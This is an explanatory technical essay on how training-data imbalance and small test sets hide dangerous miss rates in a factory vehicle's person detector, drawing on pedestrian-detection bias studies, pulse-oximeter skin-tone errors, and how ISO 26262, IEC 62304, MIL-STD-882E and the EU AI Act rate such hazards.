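The team can partly correct a wrong proportion by calculation. If the network misses 0.2 percent of people in good light and 2 percent in dim light, a test set with 5 percent dim images gives an overall miss rate of 0.29 percent. With the true proportions, the rate is

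$$0.7 \times 0.2\% + 0.3 \times 2\% = 0.74\%$$

The team can correct the training similarly by giving each dim image a weight of $0.30/0.05 = 6$. If the dataset has no dim images, the team has none to reweight and can't measure their miss rate for the formula, so it has to take new pictures or keep the vehicle out of dim aisles.

It might seem that a dataset with exactly the real proportions would be ideal, but it can leave a rare and dangerous condition badly under-trained. Let 99 percent of the people in the images be staff in vests and 1 percent visitors without them, just as on the factory floor. Looking only at images with people, training minimizes

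$$0.99\,L_{\text{staff}} + 0.01\,L_{\text{visitors}}$$

where each $L$ is the average loss for that group. Reducing the visitors' loss by 0.5 improves this sum by 0.005. Reducing the staff's loss by just 0.00505 improves it equally. So a network that becomes slightly more confident about people it already detects makes as much progress, by this measure, as one that learns to recognise visitors. A large network may be able to do both, but the training objective gives it little reason to.

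Combinations are rarer still. In 10,000 such images there are about 100 visitors, and if 2 percent of them crouch, only about two images show a crouching visitor. *Challenges of Machine Learning* calls infrequent combinations *corner cases* and warns that rare examples missing from the data can carry a substantial risk of an accident, even if they barely affect the average.

For these reasons, a training set for a safety function should often contain a much higher proportion of visitors than the factory does. The best way to do this is to photograph more of them. Repeating the existing 100 images twenty times gives visitors more weight, but the images still show the same few people in the same clothes, and the network may memorise them. According to Ashmore and colleagues, giving rare images more weight in the loss can also be ineffective for deep networks that go through the training data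 many times.

If the team deliberately makes people much more common in the training set than they normally are on the factory floor, the network's scores will tend to be too high, and the team must recalibrate them before using them to set a decision threshold. The test set needs enough visitors for the team to measure separately how often the network misses them. The team can then weight the results to restore the real proportions.

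### Visitors without vests

Suppose the factory vehicle has 100,000 encounters with people a year. Staff in high-visibility vests account for 99 percent of them and visitors without vests for 1 percent. The network misses 0.1 percent of the staff and 5 percent of the visitors:

| Group | Encounters a year | Miss rate | Misses a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff in vests | 99,000 | 0.1% | 99 |
| Visitors without vests | 1,000 | 5% | 50 |
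| Everyone | 100,000 | 0.149% | 149 |

The overall miss rate of 0.149 percent is close to the staff's 0.1 percent, so a manager who saw only the overall rate would have no reason to suspect a problem with visitors. Yet visitors account for a third of all misses, and in any one encounter the network is 50 times as likely to miss a visitor as a member of staff. Most of the 149 misses need not injure anyone, since injury also depends on what the rest of the vehicle does next.

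The overall rate is also a poor guide to improvements. Halving the miss rate for staff would leave about 99.5 misses a year, while reducing the visitors' rate to 0.1 percent instead would leave 100. The two networks would have almost the same overall rate, but the first would still miss one in twenty visitors.

The comparison changes again when risk is measured per person over a year. Suppose the 99,000 staff encounters involve 100 workers and the 1,000 visitor encounters involve 200 visitors. Each worker then meets the vehicle 990 times a year and is missed about once on average, while each visitor meets it five times and is missed 0.25 times on average. The network is far more likely to miss a visitor in any one encounter, but a worker faces more misses over the year because they are there every day. A team that looked only at the ratio of 50 to 1 might neglect the workers, who account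 for 99 misses, the majority of the total.

### What a hundred test cases can establish

A random sample of 10,000 encounters would contain about 100 visitors, and the network would miss about five of them. Five misses in 100 are enough to show that something is wrong, but they are compatible with a true miss rate from about 1.6 to 11.3 percent.

A clean result is more easily misread. Suppose the team retrains the network and it then detects all 100 visitors in a new test. If the true miss rate is $p$ and the cases are independent, the probability of this result is $(1-p)^{100}$. The largest rate that would still give a clean test at least 5 percent of the time satisfies

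$$(1-p)^{100} = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/100} \approx 0.03$$

If the network misses none of 100 test cases, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 3 percent, at 95 percent confidence. At that rate, it would miss about 30 of 1,000 visitor encounters a year. The test cannot establish that visitors are now as safe as staff, but it is good evidence that the miss rate has fallen from 5 percent, because a network with the old rate would pass only about 0.6 percent of the time.

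As a rule of thumb, if a network has no misses in $n$ independent cases, its true miss rate could still be as high as about $3/n$. To support the claim that the miss rate is at most 0.1 percent, the team would need about 3,000 visitor cases with no misses. Collecting that many by randomly sampling encounters would take three years, so the team would have to ask volunteers in ordinary clothes to walk in front of the vehicle's camera under controlled conditions. If the network missed one of the 3,000, the upper limit on the miss rate would rise to about 0.16 percent.

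The condition of independence is hard to meet. Thirty frames of one visitor crossing the aisle are not thirty independent cases, just as nine frames of the crouching worker were not nine independent chances to detect him. Images of a hundred visitors on the same sunny morning are not fully independent either, because they share the same light. And if a visitor appears in both the training and the test images, the result may only show that the network has memorized her. Splitting the data by person and by day, instead of by frame, prevents this overlap and partly solves the other two problems.

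### Children and pedestrian detectors

No published test concerns this invented factory, but several research groups have compared miss rates for different groups of pedestrians in street scenes.

Li, Sarro and colleagues (2023), in *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street*, tested eight detectors on four collections of road images. Two annotators labelled the age group and gender of pedestrians who were at least 50 pixels high and almost fully visible. One collection already had skin tone labels. In the first version of the paper, they reported that the detectors missed dark-skinned pedestrians 7.52 percentage points more often than light-skinned ones on average. King's College London publicised this finding in *Driverless cars worse at detecting children and darker skinned pedestrians say scientists*.

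*Bias Behind the Wheel*, a revised and retitled paper, no longer supports its original finding that pedestrian detectors miss dark-skinned people more often than light-skinned people. The average gap is now 0.44 percentage points and not statistically significant. Even in the first version, two of the eight detectors, YOLOX and RetinaNet, had gaps of about 30 points and accounted for nearly all of the average. In the revised results, neither misses dark-skinned people even one point more often at any of three levels of image contrast. A safety team that relied on the first version would have looked for the wrong flaw. The revision doesn't rule out an effect of skin tone, because the labels came from one collection and included only 789 dark-skinned people.

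In the revised version, the detectors still missed more children than adults, averaging 43.89 percent of children and 23.75 percent of adults, and the gap was wider at night. Only 591 of the 20,115 people with age labels were children. Li and colleagues checked whether this imbalance had distorted the result by removing up to 80 percent of the adults from the test, and the gap remained. That is reassuring about the measurement, but removing adults at random should hardly change their miss rate anyway. The check also did not test whether the detectors had seen too few children in training, because the training data stayed the same.

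The paper's results for rain show the limits of small test groups. The average age gap was almost identical in rain (21.57 points) and without it (21.28 points), but three of the four detectors designed specifically for pedestrians no longer showed a significant gap in rain. The paper suggests that rain might reduce bias. However, every miss rate for children in rain is a multiple of 5 percent, which suggests that the sample contained about twenty children, and with so few, a large gap can easily fail a significance test.

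Size is the most likely cause of the age gap. Li and colleagues found that children and missed pedestrians both tend to occupy small areas of the image. With the factory's 500-pixel camera, a child 1.1 metres tall at a distance of 20 metres is 27.5 pixels high, the same as a 1.7-metre adult at about 31 metres. To separate the causes, a team could compare children with adults of the same height in the image. If the network missed both equally often, a finer grid would probably help more than adding pictures of children. If it still missed more children, the training data would be a more likely cause.

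*Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* had already found an age gap in 2019. It compared 33 mostly older methods, and 27 of them missed children more often than adults. On average, the miss rate for children was 1.3 times the rate for adults. The difference between men and women was not significant.

### Side views and hidden legs

The number of images of a group in a dataset doesn't reliably predict how well detectors will find people in that group. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) tested eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians from 31 European cities. A program used marked joints to classify each person's legs as together or apart and their elbows as bent or straight, and existing labels gave the direction they faced. The detectors were worse at finding people with their legs together, people with straight elbows and people seen from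 the side.

Rarity probably doesn't fully explain the difference, because detectors had more trouble with straight elbows even though about three quarters of the pedestrians had them. (The detectors learned from other collections, but ordinary street scenes probably have similar proportions.) A bent arm may make a human outline easier to distinguish from a post. Whatever the reason, balancing the images by elbow position would not necessarily remove the difference.

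The weakness on side views is especially worrying on a road because a pedestrian seen from the side is typically crossing in front of the car. A worker seen from the side in the vehicle's aisle is typically crossing in front of it too.

Hiding a person's legs raised the miss rate more than hiding their face. At a decision threshold of 0.25, the detector ALFNet had a miss rate 28.7 percentage points higher when the left ankle was hidden, but only 4.5 points higher when the left eye was hidden. In a factory, pallets and low crates hide workers' lower bodies. A team that photographed people only in open aisles might therefore have many workers in its dataset but none with their legs hidden.

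With so many pedestrians, even a trivial difference can be statistically significant, which is the opposite of the problem with the children in the rain. Khoshkdahan and colleagues therefore also measure the size of each difference in a way that does not depend on the number of people. Of the detectors they compared, Cascade R-CNN had both the lowest overall miss rate and the smallest differences between groups, so accuracy and equal treatment do not always conflict.

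### Oxygen readings and skin tone

The pedestrian studies measured missed detections in pictures, not injuries. An example from patient care is closer to real harm, although it involves a sensor instead of a learned model. A *pulse oximeter* is a clip that shines light through a finger to estimate how much oxygen the blood carries. During the covid-19 pandemic, England's health service supplied oximeters to patients at home. It advised them to seek medical help at readings of 94 percent or lower and to go to an emergency department at 92 percent or lower.

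In *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026) tested five oximeter models from that scheme on 903 patients in 24 intensive care units. They compared 11,018 readings with blood samples taken at the same time, and measured skin tone with an instrument instead of inferring it from ethnicity. At the same true oxygen level, the oximeters gave readings 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher for patients with dark skin than for those with light skin.

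The consequences were much larger than one would expect from those numbers. When the blood sample showed an oxygen saturation of 92 percent or less, the clips still displayed more than 94 percent in 7.6 to 62.2 percent of readings for dark skin, depending on the model, and in 1.2 to 26.9 percent for light skin. Such a reading would have given a patient at home no reason to call for help.

An invented example shows how a small shift can have such a large effect. Suppose a patient's true level is 92 percent and the random errors of a clip follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 points. If the clip is right on average, it shows more than 94 percent in about 16 percent of readings. If it reads 1 point too high on average, this happens in about 31 percent, almost twice as often. The usual measure of overall accuracy combines both kinds of error:

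$$\sqrt{\text{average error}^2 + \text{standard deviation}^2}$$

The overall error rises only from 2.0 to about 2.2, because random error dominates it. In the real study, too, overall accuracy showed no clear pattern by skin tone. The international standard for oximeters relies on this one measure and requires observations from only ten people, of any skin tone, so a manufacturer could comply and never notice the problem. In a draft guideline, the US regulator asks for at least 150 people with varied skin tones. But Martin and colleagues point out that the guideline would still allow a variation of 1.5 points, the upper end of what they found.

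More varied calibration data might not fix the cause. *Characterizing the influence of skin pigmentation on pulse oximetry* reports an experiment on pigs in which pigment made the absorption of red light respond less to changes in oxygen, so the error begins in the signal. *Cause, effect, and remediation of melanin-associated bias in pulse oximetry* recommends light sources that emit a single pure colour. In the factory, this would be like replacing the camera instead of photographing more visitors.

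The study's patients were critically ill, and poor circulation may have made the errors larger than they would be in patients at home. Doctors did not use the test readings for treatment, so the study measured missed warnings, not deaths. But a missed warning can easily delay treatment, particularly for a patient alone at home.

### Unsafe, unfair or both

The oximeter's errors are both a safety problem and a fairness problem, because a missed warning can harm a patient and the errors affect people with dark skin more. *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (2026) notes that unequal detection of pedestrians can also be both. It also examines whether language models that make driving decisions share human drivers' racial and gender biases in deciding whether to yield. A car with such biases could be more dangerous to some pedestrians even if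 it detected all of them equally well.

Poor detection of people seen from the side, by contrast, is a safety problem that isn't unfair to any particular group, since everyone appears side-on to approaching cars when crossing a road. A fairness review organised by gender, age and skin tone would not find it. The factory's visitors are a less clear case. Discrimination law doesn't usually protect them as a group, but the factory exposes them to a danger they have no way of knowing about. The safety team has to deal with the system's failures to detect visitors whether or not anyone calls those failures unfair.

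Unequal error can also be unfair without being dangerous, as with the lending software mentioned earlier. Whether it is dangerous depends as much on where the software is used as on the software itself. A camera-operated door that often fails to recognise people with dark skin is an insult in an office corridor, but it could be deadly as the only way out of a burning room.

A detector can miss two groups equally often and still be unsafe. Among the eight detectors that Li and colleagues tested, CSP had the smallest gap between adults and children, about 13 points, but it missed half of the children. Cascade R-CNN had a gap of about 21 points but missed only 27 percent of the children. Choosing CSP for its smaller gap would therefore nearly double the number of children missed. At the factory, the team could equalise the miss rates by making the network worse at finding staff, but this would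 make nobody safer. Setting a maximum miss rate for each group avoids this mistake, and the team can examine the remaining gap separately.

Some measures of fairness are also unsuitable for a warning system. Liu and Yu explain that no model can satisfy all the common measures when the condition occurs more often in one group than in another. If 10 percent of one group and 20 percent of another have a disease, a perfect test warns twice as large a share of the second group. Requiring equal shares would force the test to miss sick people or alarm healthy ones. For safety, the share of sick people the test misses in each group usually matters more.

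The choice of which groups to compare can leave people out. Ashmore and colleagues define unwanted bias as a systematic error that gives an unfair advantage to a privileged class of system *users*, but a visitor in the vehicle's path is not a user of the vehicle. Li and colleagues considered only gender, age and skin tone because annotators could recognise these fairly reliably in street images, and they name disability as an attribute that annotators could not. Their study therefore has no miss rate for wheelchair users, who may be low in the image and have their legs partly hidden.

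Under China's guideline for medical AI, manufacturers should test how performance varies with factors such as age, gender, disease subtype and recording equipment. These factors suit safety work because they include technical conditions as well as groups of people. According to Liu and Yu, whose affiliations include a research institute of the device maker United Imaging, manufacturers can respond to a weakness by restricting the device's use and adding a warning. The factory could similarly require visitors to wear vests, but the network would still miss visitors who weren't wearing them.

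## When do safety standards let a hazard be set aside?

Once the factory's team knows that its network misses crouching workers and visitors without vests, it has to decide how much work to put into each flaw. Safety standards provide formal tests for this, in which an analyst rates the hazard. If the rating is low enough, the manufacturer needs no safety measures beyond the care it would take with any product. The tests use different criteria, and they differ on whether a protective device such as the laser scanner can lower the rating. The same network can therefore need strict safety measures under one standard and almost none under another.

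### Severity, exposure and controllability

ISO 26262, the car standard for malfunctions, has the best-known rating scheme. Schildbach (2018), in *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles*, describes how it works. Analysts combine each possible malfunction with the driving situations in which it could be dangerous, and give each combination three ratings:

- *Severity* runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (fatal injuries).
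- *Exposure* is how often the vehicle is in that situation, from E0 (almost never) to E4 (very frequently).
- *Controllability* is how well an average driver could still avoid the harm, from C0 (generally controllable) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control).

Together the ratings determine an *automotive safety integrity level* (ASIL), from A, the least strict, to D. Schildbach's shortcut is to add the three numbers. A sum of 10 gives level D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. If the sum is 6 or less, or if any rating is zero, the result is *QM*, for quality management, and the manufacturer needs no safety measures beyond its normal engineering practice.

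For example, suppose that a driver rides on the factory vehicle. (ISO 26262 covers only road vehicles, but its arithmetic is easy to try out here.) The network fails to detect a worker in a dim aisle, and the loaded vehicle could crush him against a rack, so the severity is S3. The driver would usually notice and brake in time, so the controllability is C2. If people use the aisle all day, exposure is E4. If they hardly ever use it, exposure is E1:

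$$\text{busy aisle: } 3+4+2=9 \;\Rightarrow\; \text{level C} \qquad\qquad \text{empty aisle: } 3+1+2=6 \;\Rightarrow\; \text{QM}$$

The table of levels in *Enhancing Autonomous Driving Safety Analysis with Generative AI* (2024) also gives QM for the empty aisle. The network and the possible injury are the same in both cases, so the levels differ only because of an estimate of how often people use the aisle.

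*Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020) explains that engineers write a *safety goal* for every hazardous event not rated QM, and derive all later safety requirements from these goals. An event rated QM has no safety goal, so nobody has to design or test anything specifically to prevent it.

Exposure measures only how likely the situation is. Teams rate the hazard as if the malfunction has occurred, so they cannot get a lower level by showing that their network rarely misses people.

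The scheme can also rank a potentially fatal event below one that causes only light injuries. An event with severity S1, exposure E4 and controllability C3 adds up to 8 and gets level B, while the fatal accident in the empty aisle gets QM. This can be reasonable, because frequent injuries may do more harm in total than one very unlikely death. The standard's guidance defines E3 as 1 to 10 percent of operating time and E4 as more than 10 percent, so one step of exposure is roughly a factor of ten. Moving from light injuries to death is two steps of severity, so it counts about as much as a hundredfold increase in exposure. Analysts who consider a death much worse than a hundred light injuries would want a stricter rule for S3.

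### When there is no driver

The factory vehicle has no driver, and this alone changes its ratings. According to Schildbach, controllability generally rises to C3 at high levels of automation, because the people in the vehicle may be unable to take control. The levels for the dim aisle, with severity S3, then become:

| Exposure | With a driver (C2) | Without a driver (C3) |
|---|---|---|
| E4 | C | D |
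| E3 | B | C |
| E2 | A | B |
| E1 | QM | A |

Without a driver, a potentially fatal event gets QM only if analysts rate its exposure as zero.

Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues (2026), in *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles*, go further and argue that controllability cannot apply directly to driverless vehicles, because it concerns the driver's reactions. This is a little too strong, since the definition in the standard's 2018 edition covers the reactions of everyone involved, which can include people outside the vehicle. A worker who jumps aside therefore counts in principle, but the team can hardly assume that a worker with his back to the vehicle will do so.

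Shinde and colleagues propose to assess the vehicle's fallback instead, meaning its ability to reach a safe state in time when the main system fails. They grade this ability from T0, a seamless transfer to a backup, to T3, no usable fallback. A grade must come with the conditions under which it holds, the number of trials and a lower confidence limit for the success rate. They also compare the grade that designers claim with the one that tests support:

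$$\Delta T = T_{\text{achievable}} - T_{\text{designed}}$$

If the factory's designers claimed T0 for the laser scanner's emergency stop but tests in a dusty aisle supported only T2, the gap would be 2. Shinde and colleagues would reject the claim for dusty aisles until somebody changed the design or kept the vehicle out of those aisles.

This is a useful way to check a fallback, but it is less suitable for setting an integrity level. Shinde and colleagues present it as a supplement to ISO 26262 but also suggest treating it as part of controllability in the ASIL assessment. The vehicle would then get a lower level because the scanner works, and engineers could use that lower level to develop the scanner less strictly. It would be safer to rate the vehicle without the scanner, then use the fallback tests to show that the scanner works.

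### Harm without a malfunction

Many dataset flaws involve no malfunction, so this scheme doesn't cover them. They fall under ISO 21448, the car standard that Burton's causal model starts from. *Risk Management Core* (2023) says it mostly refers to ISO 26262 for evaluating risk.

The two standards still use different tests. Analysts using ISO 21448 rate severity and controllability but do not assign an integrity level. They can set a hazardous event aside if either rating is zero, meaning that nobody would be hurt or people could generally avoid the harm. For other events, the team must define how much risk is acceptable and give evidence that the remaining risk is no higher. Frequency matters at that point, but a low frequency does not remove the event from the analysis.

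The accident in the empty aisle has severity S3 and controllability C2. If a malfunction causes it, ISO 26262 rates it QM and the safety analysis can stop. The team still has to consider whether a gap in the training images could cause the same accident without a malfunction, because both ratings are above zero.

### Whether the laser scanner counts

If analysts rate the network alone first, the rating is high, and the laser scanner then counts as one of the measures for reducing the risk. The rating may be low if they take the scanner into account before rating the network.

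Under ISO 26262, analysts ignore a function's internal safety mechanisms when they rate it, but they may take account of sufficiently independent measures outside it. The rating can therefore depend on where they draw the function's boundary. If the function is "avoid collisions" and includes the camera and the scanner, the scanner doesn't lower the rating. A supplier that defines the function as "detect people by camera" could argue that the scanner is an outside measure and that its product deserves a lower rating.

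The scanner can also help after the rating through *ASIL decomposition*, in which engineers divide a requirement between redundant elements. According to Schildbach, each element must be able to fulfil the requirement on its own, and the elements must be sufficiently independent. One permitted division of a level D requirement gives level D to the scanner and QM to the network. Engineers write the network's level as QM(D), with the original level in brackets.

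A rating of QM means that the event itself needs no special measures, whereas QM(D) means that the event needs the strictest measures and the scanner provides them. If somebody drops the "(D)" when copying the label, the next engineer could remove the scanner without realising that the network's rating depended on it.

Under IEC 62304, the standard for medical device software, analysts consider risk controls outside the software before assigning it a safety class. They assume that the software will fail. In the version amended in 2015, software is in class A, the least demanding, if it cannot contribute to a hazardous situation, or if it can but the external controls make the risk acceptable. If the risk remains unacceptable, software that could cause a minor injury is in class B, and software that could cause serious injury or death is in class C.

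Under this rule, the factory's network would be in class C without the scanner and possibly in class A with it. The rule is sensible if the scanner is independent and someone maintains it. But the outside controls may also include procedures for staff. A hospital might rely on a nurse to check the dose a program suggests, and the class A rating would then depend on how well nurses make that check on a busy night.

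In aviation, analysts classify failures by their effect on the aircraft, its crew and its passengers. A failure has *no safety effect* if, for example, it neither reduces what the aircraft can do nor adds to the crew's work. Software that can contribute only to such failures is in level E and needs no safety assurance. Even a slight increase in the crew's workload counts as a minor effect and puts the software in level D.

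A backup can lower a system's aviation rating only to a limited extent. Losing one of two independent systems may have only a minor effect, but analysts also have to classify the loss of both. If that could be catastrophic, both systems contribute to a catastrophic failure. Because they are independent, one of them can have a lower assurance level, but generally by no more than two steps, from A to C. By the same logic, the network could not be in level E, because a person could die if both the network and the scanner missed him.

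MIL-STD-882E, a safety standard of the US Department of Defense, combines severity with how much control the software has. Slides from NDIA, an American defence industry association, reproduce its matrix, in which index 1 requires the most thorough checks:

| Control by the software | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Semi-autonomous | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
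| Redundant, fault-tolerant | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Influential | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The scanner would probably move the network from "autonomous" to "redundant, fault-tolerant". For a hazard that could kill someone, this would change the index from 1 to 2, so the team could do somewhat less checking but could not stop. Index 5 is for software with no safety impact. According to other NDIA slides, software meets that description only if it neither controls safety-significant equipment nor supplies or carries safety-significant information. A program that counts people for the canteen would qualify, even if it used the same network and made the same mistakes.

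The matrix leaves out how often the software fails. According to a third set of slides, also from NDIA, analysts typically set the probability of a software failure to 1 when they calculate how failures combine. They use this cautious value because a realistic one is hard to obtain, and it prevents an optimistic test result from lowering the rating.

In MIL-STD-882E, the term "safety-critical" applies when the possible accident is catastrophic or critical, as NDIA explains. An accident in which one worker breaks an ankle and recovers after a few weeks off work would normally count as marginal. A flaw that can cause such an accident may therefore be "safety-related" without being "safety-critical", and a manager who hears only that it is not safety-critical could easily conclude that nobody will get hurt.

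### Risk priority numbers

The ML FMEA's risk priority number is a simpler way to rank flaws. Its three ratings, for severity, occurrence and detection, typically run from 1 to 10, and a high detection rating means the failure is hard to detect.

Suppose that one flaw could kill a worker but is rare and easy to detect, while another could cause a minor injury and has middling ratings throughout:

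$$10 \times 2 \times 2 = 40 \qquad\qquad 4 \times 4 \times 4 = 64$$

The potentially fatal flaw ranks lower. If the company investigated only flaws with a number of 50 or more, it would fix the one that causes minor injuries but not the one that could be fatal.

The ratings are also unsuitable for multiplication. They put failures in order, but a severity of 10 isn't necessarily two and a half times as bad as a severity of 4. The company could square its severity ratings without changing their order, and get

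$$100 \times 2 \times 2 = 400 \qquad\qquad 16 \times 4 \times 4 = 256$$

The potentially fatal flaw now ranks first, although nothing about the factory has changed. The original ranking depended partly on an arbitrary choice of numbers.

The usual fix for relying on the product of the severity, occurrence and detection ratings is to screen on severity first. The team reviews every failure with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its product, and uses the other ratings only to decide the order of work. In 2019 the American and German car industries' joint handbook on failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) moved partway toward this by replacing the product with a priority table that gives severity more weight.

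SoS-VO's *Systems and Software Engineering Standards for the Automotive Domain* reports that Volpe, a US government transport research centre, reviewed the draft ISO 26262 and similarly recommended assigning integrity levels (ASILs) by severity alone. The potentially fatal accident would then get the same level in the busy aisle and the empty one. Manufacturers would not have to rely on doubtful estimates of exposure, but they would have to spend as much on very unlikely accidents as on likely ones.

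Severity screening would rule out few flaws for the factory vehicle, because almost any flaw that makes the network miss people could contribute to a death. The team would still need evidence about how often each flaw leads to a miss and what the rest of the vehicle does when that happens. The screen is most useful for keeping the team from setting aside a potentially fatal flaw before anyone has looked for that evidence.

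### Grave and minor consequences

Kush Varshney, a machine-learning researcher at IBM, proposed a much coarser division in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (2016). In *Type A* applications, such as medical diagnosis, safety matters and a low average error is not enough. In *Type B* applications, such as film recommendations, mistakes have only minor consequences, and developers can simply minimise the average error.

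Varshney defines safety as reducing both risk and *epistemic uncertainty* (uncertainty from a lack of knowledge) for outcomes severe enough to count as harmful. This severity condition justifies his division. A film service may know very little about viewers in a new country, but a wrong guess wastes a viewer's evening at worst. The factory's team also knows little about how its network responds to a person on a ladder, and this ignorance is itself a safety problem because the next encounter could injure someone.

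Which type a project belongs to is a good first question, and the division explains why the usual machine-learning practice of tuning for average accuracy works well for some products and badly for others. It is less useful for judging individual flaws. The factory vehicle is clearly a Type A application, but the team cannot tell from that whether a coarse detection grid matters at 1.5 metres per second. A model can also move from one type to the other. If the factory first used its person detector to switch off the lights in empty offices and later installed it in the vehicle, the developers' reasons for ignoring rare misses would no longer apply.

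### Safety components in European law

In the European Union, the classification of an AI component can also determine a manufacturer's legal duties. Under the AI Act, an AI system built into a regulated product is *high-risk* if it meets two conditions: it is a *safety component*, and the product requires a conformity assessment by a third party. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the definition of a safety component in July 2026. A component now qualifies if at least one of these statements is true:

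- It fulfils a safety function, which means that its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of persons or property.
- Its failure or malfunctioning endangers the health and safety of persons or property.

The amendment adds that AI systems used solely for non-safety purposes, such as convenience, automation, performance optimisation or quality control, are not safety components unless their failure would endanger health and safety. A manufacturer therefore can't avoid the classification just by describing a dangerous component as a convenience. The exception mentions only health and safety, whereas the definition also covers property, so it is less clear whether a convenience feature that could damage only property is a safety component.

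The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat an AI system as a safety component if it fulfils a safety function or if its malfunction could be dangerous. A vision system that detects people in a robot cell and triggers a safe stop to prevent injury meets the first condition. An AI system that makes a gas heater burn more efficiently does not, but it meets the second if the heater's design means that a malfunction could lead to carbon monoxide, fire or an explosion. A system that only learns when a household wants its heating on would normally meet neither, because its failure leads to discomfort or a higher bill.

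The draft predates the July amendment and quotes the old definition, but it describes a safety function in nearly the same way as the new text. A companion document, the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), says that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The final version should appear by the end of 2026, according to *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026*, a guide by the compliance software vendor Secure Privacy.

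The factory vehicle is harder to classify than the robot cell. If its manufacturer states that the network is there to protect people, the network is a safety component even though the vehicle also has a scanner. If the manufacturer instead states that the scanner protects people and the network only saves time by distinguishing workers from crates, the classification depends on whether a person the network misses is in danger despite the scanner. The Commission's draft requires more than a theoretical possibility of failure and considers the product as a whole, so a reliable scanner probably counts against classifying the network as a safety component. But the draft has no explicit rule for redundant protection, so a manufacturer that relied on this reading would be taking a legal risk.

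The Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, defines a safety component more narrowly. The component must be designed or intended to fulfil a safety function, its failure must endanger people, and its supplier must place it on the market independently. The machine must also be able to work without it or with an ordinary part in its place. A network that the manufacturer builds into its own vehicle is not sold independently, so it falls outside this definition. That does not exempt the network, because the regulation separately lists machines with embedded machine-learning systems that ensure safety functions and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". A third party must assess the learned system in these machines. Manufacturers could dispute whether "self-evolving" covers a network that stops learning before delivery.

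The AI Act and the Machinery Regulation overlap. Under the July amendment, the AI Act's definition still decides whether an AI system in a machine is high-risk, and the Commission's draft says that definitions in other product laws are irrelevant to that question. But most of the detailed requirements will come from the Machinery Regulation, and the Commission must add them to it so that they apply by 2 August 2028.

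A safety component can also be classed as not high-risk if its product needs no third-party assessment. A buyer can therefore infer from "not high-risk" which legal duties apply, but not whether a failure could injure someone.

### The same network under six tests

The table shows the results of applying the tests to the factory's driverless vehicle in a busy aisle, with the scanner fitted and working. Only the AI Act would apply to this vehicle. The other rows show the result that each standard's reasoning would give.

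| Test | Likely result for the network | Effect of the scanner |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Level D, or QM(D) after decomposition | Lowers the network's level only after the rating, if it is part of the same function |
| ISO 21448 | Stays in the analysis | Helps to show that the remaining risk is acceptable |
| IEC 62304 | Class A if the scanner makes the risk acceptable, otherwise class C | Counts before the rating |
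| Aviation | Not level E | Can lower the level by a limited amount |
| MIL-STD-882E | Index 2 | Changes the index from 1 to 2 |
| EU AI Act | Safety component if its purpose is to protect people, otherwise uncertain | Irrelevant to the stated purpose, but probably relevant to the danger from a failure |

Only the medical standard would clearly let the team put this network in the lowest category because of the scanner. Manufacturers must still manage the risk of the whole device under ISO 14971, including the controls that justified the low class. The label becomes dangerous when it is used outside that setting. For example, a supplier might describe its person detector as "class A" because every device it had been used in had an independent stop. A factory that bought the detector for a vehicle without a scanner would then be relying on protection it did not have.

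Teams can reduce this danger by recording, with every low rating, the test they used, the worst injury they considered, and the controls they relied on. For the network, the entry might be "IEC 62304 class A; possible death; depends on the laser scanner stopping the vehicle". An engineer who later wanted to move the scanner would then know to review the rating. If the entry were only "not safety-critical", the engineer would have no such warning, and because low-rated flaws get little further testing, the team might not discover the mistake until the vehicle hit someone.

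## Which model errors matter for safety?

A rating scheme tells analysts how seriously to take an accident, but they must first work out whether a particular flaw can lead to one. No single standard lays out the steps for this. Taken together, though, published methods suggest five questions:

1. Does the flaw change the model's outputs in this operating context? Smith and colleagues note that not every way a component can fail contributes to a hazard. A gap in the training images is harmless if the vehicle's camera never films what is missing.
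2. Does the error last long enough to affect an action? Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, calculate how many frames a detector must miss before a car crashes.
3. Can that action harm someone? Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues (2020), in *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings*, start from what a car must do at a crossing and work back to what its network must detect.
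4. Does an independent risk control intervene in time? Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), in *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems*, plan for separate monitors that guard a learned component.
5. Is there evidence for each answer? In the stop-sign example by Hawkins, developers attach their test results to claims in a written safety argument.

A model flaw can't cause a given accident if it doesn't change the outputs, if the error is too brief to matter, or if the resulting action can't hurt anyone. If a risk control is all that prevents the injury, the flaw is tolerable only while that control works.

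### From missed frames to a crash

An ordinary test counts every miss equally, whether the missed car is 5 metres away or 80. Salay and colleagues count only errors that belong to a *hazardous misperception pattern*, which combines a driving situation with a sequence of errors that could cause a crash in it. In their worked example, a self-driving car approaches a stopped car at up to 40 km/h, and its detector searches laser measurements for objects ten times a second.

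A single missed frame has no effect, because a *tracker*, a program that stores objects detected in earlier frames, keeps the stopped car in memory until the detector has missed it in nine frames in a row. The moving car then stops braking. Using physics and simulation, Salay and colleagues found that interrupting the braking for 0.48 seconds is enough to cause a crash in the worst case. This interruption lasts five more frames, so the detector has to miss the stopped car in at least 14 frames in a row to cause a crash.

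They then multiply three probabilities:

$$P(\text{crash}) = P(\text{situation}) \times P(\text{misses} \mid \text{situation}) \times P(\text{crash} \mid \text{situation, misses})$$

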